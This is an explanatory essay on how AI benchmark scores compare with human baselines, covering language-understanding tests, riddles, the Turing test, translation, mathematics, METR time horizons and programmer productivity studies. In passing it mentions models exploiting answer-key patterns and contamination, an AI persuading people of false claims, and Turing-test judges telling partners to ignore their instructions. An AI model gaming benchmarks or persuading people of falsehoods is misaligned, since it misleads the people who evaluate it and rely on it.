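GLUE is a set of nine language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance on it by testing crowd workers who had been given brief instructions and 20 examples of each task. The workers averaged 87.1. The best machine score had risen from 70.0 at the benchmark's launch to 83.9, and the researchers warned that little room was left for improvement. By 2023 the human baseline had dropped to 23rd place in the public ranking for GLUE and 8th in the one for SuperGLUE, the harder set that replaced it.

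*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined claims that machines outperform people at natural language understanding (NLU). The best machines beat people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks and on both versions of SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia articles. But the human scores were weaker than a reader of the rankings would assume.

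*SuperGLUE* (2019) measured human performance on most of its tasks with crowd workers who had practised on up to 30 examples. It kept those who did at least as well as the median worker, paid $23.75 an hour and took the majority vote of five people on each question. The method was fairly careful, but the sample was small. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 questions and machines answered 3,245. The best machine led by 3.4 points, but chance alone could move a human score based on 100 questions by about 6 points either way.

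Other tasks took their human scores from earlier studies with lower standards. Workers on one reading task earned $3.60 an hour. SQuAD's organisers advised people to answer five questions in two minutes.

Some of the official answers were wrong. In one passage an art collector dies at 81, but the answer key for his age accepts "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" and rejects "81", so people who understand the passage lose marks. A machine can also gain marks by learning patterns in a benchmark's official answers. In one SuperGLUE task, for example, the official answer is usually "false" for a claim that follows "I don't think", although not believing a claim doesn't make it false.

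Nangia and Bowman had found evidence of this problem in GLUE. When they counted only the questions on which all five of their workers agreed, people's lead over machines grew by more than 3 points on average. On some tasks, machines did worse on these clearer questions than on the whole test, which suggests that the machines had learned quirks of the unclear ones.

Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, but they admitted that they couldn't show people were still better. The rising scores did reflect at least some real ability. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that when he first tried GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, he wanted to show that it had only memorised its answers. He later told his group that it was "much more than a party trick".

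### The scale in the charts

The best-known picture of machines overtaking people comes from Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*. Each benchmark has a line that starts at −1 and reaches 0 when a machine equals the human baseline. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, which Kiela and others wrote in 2023 to update the chart, gives the formula:

Normalised gap = (machine's score − human score) ÷ (human score − first machine's score)

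The "first machine" is the best system in the paper that introduced the benchmark. On GLUE, that system scored 70.0 and crowd workers scored 87.1. By May 2019 machines had reached 83.9, so the gap was (83.9 − 87.1) ÷ (87.1 − 70.0), or −0.19. This means machines had covered 81% of the distance from the first machine's score to the crowd workers' score.

Whether a machine scores above or below humans can depend on which humans it is compared with. The winner of the first ImageNet contest, in 2010, named 71.8% of photographs correctly, and AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012, named 84.7%. AlexNet scored lower than the better of the contest organisers' trained annotators, who managed 94.9%. But it scored higher than the median of 81% that *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports for five people, who were staff of the research group AI Impacts and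 a few friends.

| Human baseline | Calculation for AlexNet | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained annotator, 94.9% | (84.7 − 94.9) ÷ (94.9 − 71.8) | −0.44 |
| Untrained people, 81% | (84.7 − 81) ÷ (81 − 71.8) | +0.40 |

With the first baseline, AlexNet was still almost halfway back to the starting point. With the second, it was already superhuman.

A low first score also makes later machines look closer to people. If GLUE's first machine had scored 50 instead of 70, the same later score of 83.9 would have produced a gap of −0.09. The scale also doesn't show what score guessing would get. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) points out that random answers score 50% on a balanced test with two options.

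Large improvements look small near the top of a percentage scale. A machine that goes from 95% to 99.5% correct makes a tenth as many mistakes but gains only 4.5 percentage points. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that every scale of AI ability has this kind of problem, and calls present measurements "numerical gestures" towards something nobody has yet defined.

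Popular versions of the chart hide these choices. Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024) replaces the benchmarks' names with the names of abilities, so that GLUE becomes "Language understanding" and SuperGLUE "Nuanced language interpretation". The line for language understanding rises above zero when a machine beats a human baseline on GLUE's nine tasks, but a reader could easily conclude that machines understand language better than people do.

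Kiela and colleagues had warned against that conclusion in 2021, because models with superhuman scores still failed on simple examples. In one project, people wrote questions to fool a model. Systems that scored over 90% on older tests of the same skill couldn't get above 50% on the project's later rounds, where guessing among the three options would score about 33%. The result exaggerates the weakness, since the questions were meant to make a model fail. The models are also several generations old now. But the result shows how much a score can depend on who wrote the questions and why.

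Benchmark scores can level off before machines have mastered the task. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that the leading models on the LiveBench benchmark scored too close together to rank reliably, at only about 79%.

### Win rates

A legal letter or a translated article has no answer key, so testers can give a machine and a specialist the same assignment and ask other specialists which result they prefer, without telling them which one is the machine's. The machine's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, usually counting a tie as half a win. A win rate of 50% means parity with the specialists.

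When professional translators compared whole news articles in 2018, for example, they preferred Microsoft's machine translation 37% of the time and had no preference 11% of the time. Counting ties as half a win, its win rate was 42.5%. From the same results, Microsoft could have advertised that its system was "as good or better" 48% of the time, and a critic could have said it won only 37%.

A win rate measures how often one side does better, not by how much. If a specialist's letters are always slightly better than a machine's, the machine has a win rate of zero, even though most clients wouldn't notice the difference. It is more dangerous when a machine wins often but its failures are expensive. Suppose a machine drafts 100 contracts and beats a lawyer on 60 of them, and each win saves the client $100 in later corrections. If five of the other drafts leave out a clause, and each omission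 costs $10,000, the client is $44,000 worse off despite the machine's 60% win rate.

Blind comparisons also tend to leave out the beginning and end of a job. Somebody has already written clear instructions and collected the documents, as doctors had done for MYCIN, and nobody depends on the result. In ordinary work, a lawyer would often phone the client to ask what the instructions meant, or revise a letter after a complaint. But win rates also ignore price and speed, which usually favour the machine.

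### Twenty steps in a row

Many benchmarks test single steps, but most paid work requires a series of them. If a system succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, it gets through *n* steps without a mistake with probability *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*:

| Success on each step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
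| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Suppose people succeed at 99% of steps and a machine at 95%. On a benchmark of single steps, the machine is only four points behind. On a job with 20 steps, people finish 82% of the time and the machine 36%. If the machine then improves to 99%, its benchmark score rises by four points, while the number of jobs it finishes more than doubles. Someone who followed only the benchmark would first be surprised by how little the machine could do, and later by how fast that changed.

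The calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the whole job, which is often false. Suppose a check catches 90% of the machine's mistakes, and the machine can retry each of those steps once. Its success on each step rises from 95% to about 99.3%, because 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.993, and it finishes 86% of the 20-step jobs. Programming suits this method because a developer can run tests after every change and undo the ones that fail. An accountant who makes a mistake on every page can likewise produce correct accounts if she checks the totals.

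Checking helps less when mistakes are hard to see. In Carroll's experiment, students gave a high clarity rating to a fluent sentence that mistranslated the Russian. Checking can't help after an irreversible step, such as a payment to a fraudster. It can also take as much time as the machine saves. ALPAC found that its translators took just as long to correct a machine's draft as to translate from scratch.

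Failures may not be independent either. If a machine fails at every step of 5% of its jobs and at no step of the others, it succeeds at 95% of steps and finishes 95% of jobs. A single-step score alone doesn't show which of these situations applies, so testers have to set whole jobs. Researchers do this when they measure a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the system completes at a stated success rate.

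### From beginner to champion

Closeness to human performance would be a good sign of imminent success if machines usually crossed the range of human ability quickly. Several studies estimate how long machines took to get from the level of a beginner to that of the best people. They cover chess (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020), Go (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020), English draughts (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020) and the strategy video game StarCraft (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020).

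| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | About 2019 | About 21 |
| ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The dates are rough. The starting date for chess comes from a chart that cites no source, and a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960, so some programs had not reached even beginner level by then. The chess study ends in 2006 because that was when the highest-rated program first overtook the highest-rated person. If Deep Blue's victory in 1997 counts instead, the crossing took 40 years. The ImageNet figure could be too low, because Shankar's more careful comparison found that machines did not match the best human labellers until 2020, which would make it eight years.

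Going by the study's dates, chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year on average. Under the standard rating formula, a player 200 points behind the champion can expect to score about a quarter of the points in a match. At the average rate of improvement, a program that strong was still nearly five years from the champion's level, though it would have looked close. To predict a date from a distance, a forecaster needs to know how fast the machines are improving and have some reason to think the improvement will continue.

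Diabetic retinopathy is a better warning, because the first program was already close to specialists' performance. The disease is damage to the back of the eye that doctors diagnose from photographs. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with ophthalmologists on sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes they detect, and specificity, the share of healthy eyes they identify as healthy.

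| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 ophthalmologists | 82% | 95% |
| First program, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| Google's program, 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |

In 1996 the program already found more of the diseased eyes than the average ophthalmologist. But out of 1,000 healthy eyes it would have raised about 165 false alarms, compared with the doctors' 50. Programs published in 2007 and 2013 still had high false-alarm rates, and Google's was the first to match specialists on both measures. It came twenty years after the 1996 program, though Johnson gives the delay as about ten years. The studies used different sets of photographs, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

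Recent language models have advanced much faster. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that, on technical and scientific benchmarks, the best models passed average people in late 2022 and specialists about three years later, in 2025. Those benchmarks cover a wide range of subjects, whereas each of the older cases covers one task. This supports the view that something has changed, but the evidence is thin. Most of the human groups had only two to four scores, and the researchers left out 8 of their 38 benchmarks. With all 38 included, average people ranked above specialists, because testers had mostly given average people common-sense questions that machines found difficult.

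AI Impacts' list is also biased towards fast crossings, because a task can have a crossing time only if machines have finished crossing. It would leave out tasks on which machines have been stuck just below the best people for decades. Testers also compared some programs only with experts, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* mentions, so nobody can tell when those programs passed beginners.

A small and shrinking gap is a good reason to expect machines to pass the same human baseline on the same benchmark soon, as they did on GLUE and SuperGLUE, but a much weaker reason to expect them to take over a job. Narayanan and Mitchell, in *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, fault researchers who pick a benchmark that covers a tiny part of a job, extrapolate from its improving scores and announce that the whole job will be gone in three years. We can assume a good deal about what else a person can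 do if they pass a bar examination, because we know how abilities go together in people, but we can't assume the same about a machine that passes.

A large gap can also mislead. One of SuperGLUE's tasks asks which of two alternatives is the more plausible cause or effect. According to Declerck and colleagues, people scored 100% on it and the best specialised system 99.4%, but ChatGPT, without special training for the task, scored 58%, only slightly better than guessing. Yet ChatGPT could attempt almost any task that a user described in plain English, and it became the product that made language models famous.

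## How close are today's language systems to people?

GPT-4's exam results convinced many people in 2023 that machines had caught up with them. Its reported success in the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass, excited journalists and frightened lawyers. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that enthusiasts compared GPT-2 to a 12-year-old, GPT-3 to an undergraduate and the newest model to a postdoctoral researcher. They expected the series to soon lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.

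Haigh answered this argument with altered versions of the Monty Hall problem. To solve the original by reasoning, a machine would have to understand probability and know that contestants keep what is behind their door and prefer a car to a goat. ChatGPT explained the original concisely and correctly. But one of Haigh's versions had only two doors, and the host opened the second to reveal the goat, so the contestant's door had to hide the car. ChatGPT still recommended switching to the goat. Haigh concluded that it was imitating explanations of the original puzzle in its training text.

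### Memory and reasoning

Developers train language models on so much of the internet that the training text often includes benchmark questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it can turn a test of reasoning into a test of memory. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on newer ones. Results from exams written for people are easy to misread in the same way, because those exams were never designed for a candidate who had memorised thousands of books.

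Irrelevant details can also mislead a model. Researchers at Apple added such details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so he has 190. In 2025 every model the researchers tested did substantially worse with the extra details.

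Psychologists and computer scientists at Princeton University ran a larger and more careful version of Haigh's trial. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no puzzle. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered all 60 questions ten times. A hundred adults answered six questions each on paper, with no time limit.

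| Correct answers | Original riddles | Altered riddles | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

People and models made opposite mistakes. People often took real riddles literally, while 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from treating them as if they contained a trick. Their total scores were almost equal, so a benchmark that mixed the two kinds of question would have shown human parity despite this difference.

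Memorisation seems to be part of the cause. When the researchers gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue, some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they had memorised, but less likely to solve its altered version.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception to the averages and did slightly better than people on the altered riddles. It answered 91% of all the riddles correctly, so even if it solved every original, it must have solved at least about 82% of the altered ones. The models also ran with their reasoning modes off, so they answered without working through the problems at length first. That probably lowered their scores, while the people could think for as long as they liked.

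A year earlier, reasoning modes had not solved the problem. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on well-known puzzles and trivial versions of them. All the models, including the newest reasoning models of the time, did significantly worse on the trivial versions. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variations. The best models were nearly perfect on the classics but did significantly worse than people on the variations. Prompts that guided the models' reasoning helped but didn't close the gap.

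Haigh was therefore right about the chatbots of his day, and his objection still applied to most leading models in early 2026 when they answered without reasoning. Gemini's score suggests that developers can fix this weakness, and it shows that an average over several models can be a poor guide to the best one.

### Conversation

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Jones and Bergen ran this test with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). A judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Participants took turns as judge and human partner. If judges couldn't tell the difference, they would pick the machine as the person half the time.

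| Machine | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing the same character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, minimal instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 21% |

The character was a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. GPT-4.5 easily beat its human rivals when it played this character but lost to them otherwise.

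ELIZA is a useful control because it works by picking out keywords from a message and putting them into a question, so a judge who mistakes it for a person isn't paying close attention. Judges made that mistake about a quarter of the time. They were right the other three-quarters of the time, which shows that they weren't simply guessing and makes GPT-4.5's result harder to dismiss.

Even so, the judges seldom tested the machines' abilities. They made small talk in 61% of the games, and they based their decisions on style and the flow of the conversation more often than on knowledge or reasoning, by their own account. They were most accurate when they wrote something strange or told their partner to ignore its instructions. Not knowing something was a good sign that a partner was human, so a successful machine sometimes had to hide what it knew. GPT-4.5 could stand in for a stranger in a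 short chat, which is useful for fraud, but an employer couldn't judge from five minutes of small talk whether it could do a job.

### Translation and persuasion

Machine translation has a longer record. At WMT, the field's yearly competition, experts mark the errors in each machine's translation and grade their severity. They often assess a human translation the same way. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports where the human translations ranked. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, none came first in any of the three pairs. The human translation ranked second of 15 from Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 from English to Spanish. The two human translations from English to German ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

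These ranks make people look a little worse than they are. With one or two human translations against a dozen or more machine translations, a machine would usually come first even if all were equally good. The human translations ranked near the middle in Spanish and German, roughly as expected if people and machines translated equally well. The same imbalance makes the human wins of 2022 and 2023 more impressive, so the change by 2024 was large.

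Human translations also vary in quality. The 2023 translation from Chinese to English ranked twelfth of 16, and experts found at least one error in 87% of its segments, the short passages into which the organisers divide a text. This was a bad translation, so beating it doesn't show that a machine can match a good translator. All of these pairs also involve languages with plenty of training text, so the results don't show how well machines would translate a language with little written material.

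Carroll found in the 1960s that a published human translation could contain serious mistakes, but the machines of his day were so much worse that it hardly mattered. Now that machines are much better, such mistakes matter, because many automatic scoring methods compare a machine's output with a human translation and assume the human one is correct. When Kim and colleagues put wrong names into human translations, for example changing another painter's name to Pablo Picasso, the scoring methods reversed the order of as many as 8 of 36 pairs of machines.

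The competition has become harder since 2024. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that the organisers supply whole documents and professionals judge the results, so the competition no longer has the main weakness of Microsoft's 2018 test. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 48 systems and 561,481 marked errors in the 2026 evaluation. One entry was a set of "pseudo-references", built as a substitute for human translations.

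In persuasion, AI has outperformed more skilled people than the strangers in the Turing test. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with debating champions and professional canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real-money donations. The study is a preprint and may not have been peer-reviewed yet. The donations make it more convincing than a survey in which people only say they have changed their minds. But a system that persuades people of false claims would do equally well on such a test.

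### Professional documents and mathematics

*GDPval* (OpenAI, 2025) compared models with specialists on documents from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs and engineering plans. Experienced professionals wrote assignments based on their own work, along with their own answers. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared each answer with a model's, without knowing which was which. In September 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2, released that December, and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026.

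These percentages count a tie as a full success, so parity would be a little above 50%. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, for example, two equally good sides would each "win or tie" 60% of the time. GPT-5.4's score is well above that. OpenAI designed the test and reported the results for its own models, which is a reason for some caution. A more basic objection, raised in The Yale Review, is that OpenAI's claims that its models approach experts' work rest on benchmarks and not on long observation in real settings. Like most blind comparisons, GDPval also starts after somebody has written the instructions and collected the files.

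Progress in mathematics has been even faster. The fourth tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of that tier when it opened in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

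The two scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced the fourth tier from 50 problems to 43 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Fixing the answer key raises the score of a model whose right answers had been marked wrong, but this can't explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100%. The experts who wrote the test made a surprising number of mistakes, which is also a reason to be cautious about human baselines.

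The human score of 35% on FrontierMath came from a different selection of problems, and no comparable score exists for the fourth tier. Given enough time, a specialist could probably solve problems in their own subject, but few people could solve problems in every other subject. Astra covers far more subjects on this test than any one person could. But each problem has a definite answer that its author already knows. Working mathematicians also have to choose questions worth asking, sometimes without knowing whether an answer exists.

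### Time horizons

The research organisation METR estimates models' time horizons, mostly from tasks in programming and other computer work. Skilled people do the tasks first, and METR records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to their results:

Success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The model may finish such a task much sooner than a person would.

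For a model with a 50% horizon of one hour, and with *k* set to 1 for simplicity, the curve gives these success rates:

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

This is close to what METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the model's 50% horizon at about an hour and its 80% horizon at about 15 minutes, so requiring the higher success rate cut the horizon by a factor of four. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds, although METR's data can't support so precise a figure.

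METR's 50% horizons have risen quickly:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which reduced some recent values by up to 20%. That reduction is small compared with the ninetyfold increase from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5.

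METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Suppose the ten longest tasks in a test each take people 16 hours. On the curve above, a model with a 20-hour horizon would complete between five and six of them, and a model with a 40-hour horizon about seven. Luck could easily account for the difference, so the test can't distinguish a model from one with twice its horizon. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

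A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person that long, so the figure doesn't mean that it can replace someone for two working days. METR also needs tasks with clear goals that a stranger can begin without knowing the people or the history involved. Still, in 2023 GPT-4 failed half the tasks that took a person three or four minutes, and the trend since then is strong evidence against the idea that models can only answer short questions.

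### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out something unfamiliar. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.50%.

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A harness is the software that gives a model information about a task and carries out the model's actions. The second harness used features OpenAI designed to manage which information stays available to the model during a long session.

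The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing companies, because every company's model uses the same harness. But 99.9% may be the better guide for people who buy a product, because they get the model together with the software around it. A similar dispute arose over telephone transcripts, where IBM's transcribers did better partly because they could hear the whole conversation. People can remember earlier moves when they play these games, so a harness that helps a model do the same removes a handicap. Using a harness would be cheating only if it contained hints about the games.

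Both scores are far above 0.50%, so ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that models can now handle at least some kinds of novelty, an ability the altered riddles had put in doubt.

### Has AI reached the human level?

Early in 2026, four professors at the University of California San Diego argued in Nature that AI already had human-level intelligence and that the evidence was clear (Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test. The university's Erika Johnson explains that the four professors define general intelligence by breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance within them).

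In much of their case, they reject requirements that people wouldn't meet either. Nobody knows everything or can do every mental task, so they don't demand this of a machine. They don't demand a body either, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and a synthesised voice, and nobody thought him less intelligent. Nor do they rule models out for inventing facts, because people have false memories. The professors also reject commercial standards such as profitability, which they think executives confuse with intelligence.

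They then sort the evidence into three levels. A machine reaches the lowest by holding an adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal results at international olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several subjects. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people have made. They think leading models have reached the lower two, and that this is enough to call them intelligent because we call people intelligent on weaker evidence.

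Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that AGI originally meant robust and flexible ability in unfamiliar conditions, which high scores on chosen tests don't establish. They point out that developers can train models on the tests or on similar material. They also mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test by taking advantage of inexperienced judges. This objection is weaker against Jones and Bergen's study, because its judges usually recognised ELIZA as the machine.

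Their deeper objection is that the same behaviour can have different causes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among pictures they had never seen, but this did not show that they could reason about people. Similarly, models and human raters often agreed on how reliable a news source was. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, though, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident answers.

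The news example is more useful than the pigeons because it shows where a hidden difference becomes visible. An editor who checked a model only on well-known newspapers might see no difference from a human rater. The difference would appear with obscure sources, where the editor most needed advice. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can do a job has to test it on doubtful cases as well as clear ones, but doesn't have to settle what goes on inside it.

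Later results have weakened some of the critics' other claims. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggle with long tasks and unfamiliar situations. Models have since reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, and Astra has done well on games that come without instructions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also wrote that models depend on people to set up and correct their work. The gap between Astra's two scores partly supports this claim, since much of Astra's success depended on software that people had designed around it.

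Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told a panel in 2025 that language models would never reach human intelligence and that "we're missing something big still", The Decoder reports. Three years earlier, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning had written that no system trained on language alone would approximate it. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, said on the 2025 panel that "language model" was no longer an accurate name, because the newest systems also handle images and use tools. If Bengio is right, LeCun could be correct about systems trained only on language and still underestimate the products that grew out of them. High scores can't refute LeCun's view, since he never denied that such systems could do well on tests, but each success on an unfamiliar task makes it less likely that something big is missing.

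The two sides disagree more about what "human level" means than about the results. Leading systems have reached it if it means scoring at least as well as a typical person on most written tests, but not if it means being dependable wherever a competent person would be. Dependability matters more for the boom, because customers who replace an employee with a system expect it to handle the easy parts of the job too.

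### Breadth in one system

No machine in the earlier booms was both general-purpose and able to score at expert level. The recent results come from several models, so they don't show that any one model leads at everything. But GPT-4.5, GPT-5.4 and Astra are all general-purpose products, and nobody wrote separate rules for law, mathematics or small talk. Believers in the present boom are right to make this central to their case.

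But this breadth is uneven. The Yale Review uses the term "jagged intelligence" for systems that do very well on some problems and fail on others that look similar. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A person who can solve research problems in mathematics can almost certainly see that a cowboy who arrives on Friday and stays three days will leave on Monday. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops in accuracy on the altered riddles, yet it set a record on METR's long tasks in the month Anthropic released it.

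The limits of expert systems were easier for users to see. A doctor who consulted MYCIN knew that it covered only certain infections and would not have asked it about a broken leg. A language model will answer questions about either, usually in the same confident tone, so the doctor has to learn from experience which answers to trust.

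## Does closeness on tests carry over into work?

Software development is the best place to look for an answer because programmers adopted language models early and leave timestamped records of nearly everything they do.

### Programmers with and without AI

Early trials were encouraging. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports that programmers with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type, wrote a simple web server 56% faster than those without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure but objects that the task was unlike most programming and probably similar to a lot of the models' training text.

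To test AI on ordinary work, METR recruited 16 developers who had spent an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing anyway, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then chose at random whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the developers had described the tasks beforehand, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting one job into three.

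The developers completed 246 tasks, and tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. The estimate is rough because there were so few developers, and the true slowdown could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had forecast savings of nearly 40%. Programmers who report that AI saves them a fifth of their time may therefore be mistaken, and it may actually be slowing them down.

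The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also complained that it lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. The tasks took about two hours each, twice the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models the developers used.

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 others. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both margins of error extend to 9% longer, so neither result rules out a slowdown. METR considers the figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished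 none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The experiment therefore missed much of the work on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger.

The refusals show that developers value the tools, but this is weaker evidence than measured time savings. Developers in the first trial had also felt faster when they were slower, and some said working with AI took less effort.

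### A company that doubled its output

A company's own records avoid the problem of refusals. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output, measured in pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before accepting. The researchers had records for 802 developers and measured the change among the 564 who were active for at least three months.

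| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that software reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

Output reached 2.09 times its earlier level in the tenth month, but AI may not have caused all of the rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual level. The researchers think these two methods understate an effect that grows with practice. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the exact size of AI's effect remains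 uncertain.

A public target also tempts people to game it, for example by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The developers don't seem to have done this, because the typical pull request grew. But longer code isn't necessarily better, and AI can use more lines than a person would to do the same thing.

The extra work fell on reviewers. Each handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss many faults that take longer to show up.

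Developers gained much more from AI in newer code. Their output rose by 44% in collections of code that the company had started since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise could be due to chance. The projects in METR's first trial were ten years old on average, which may help explain why AI did so badly there.

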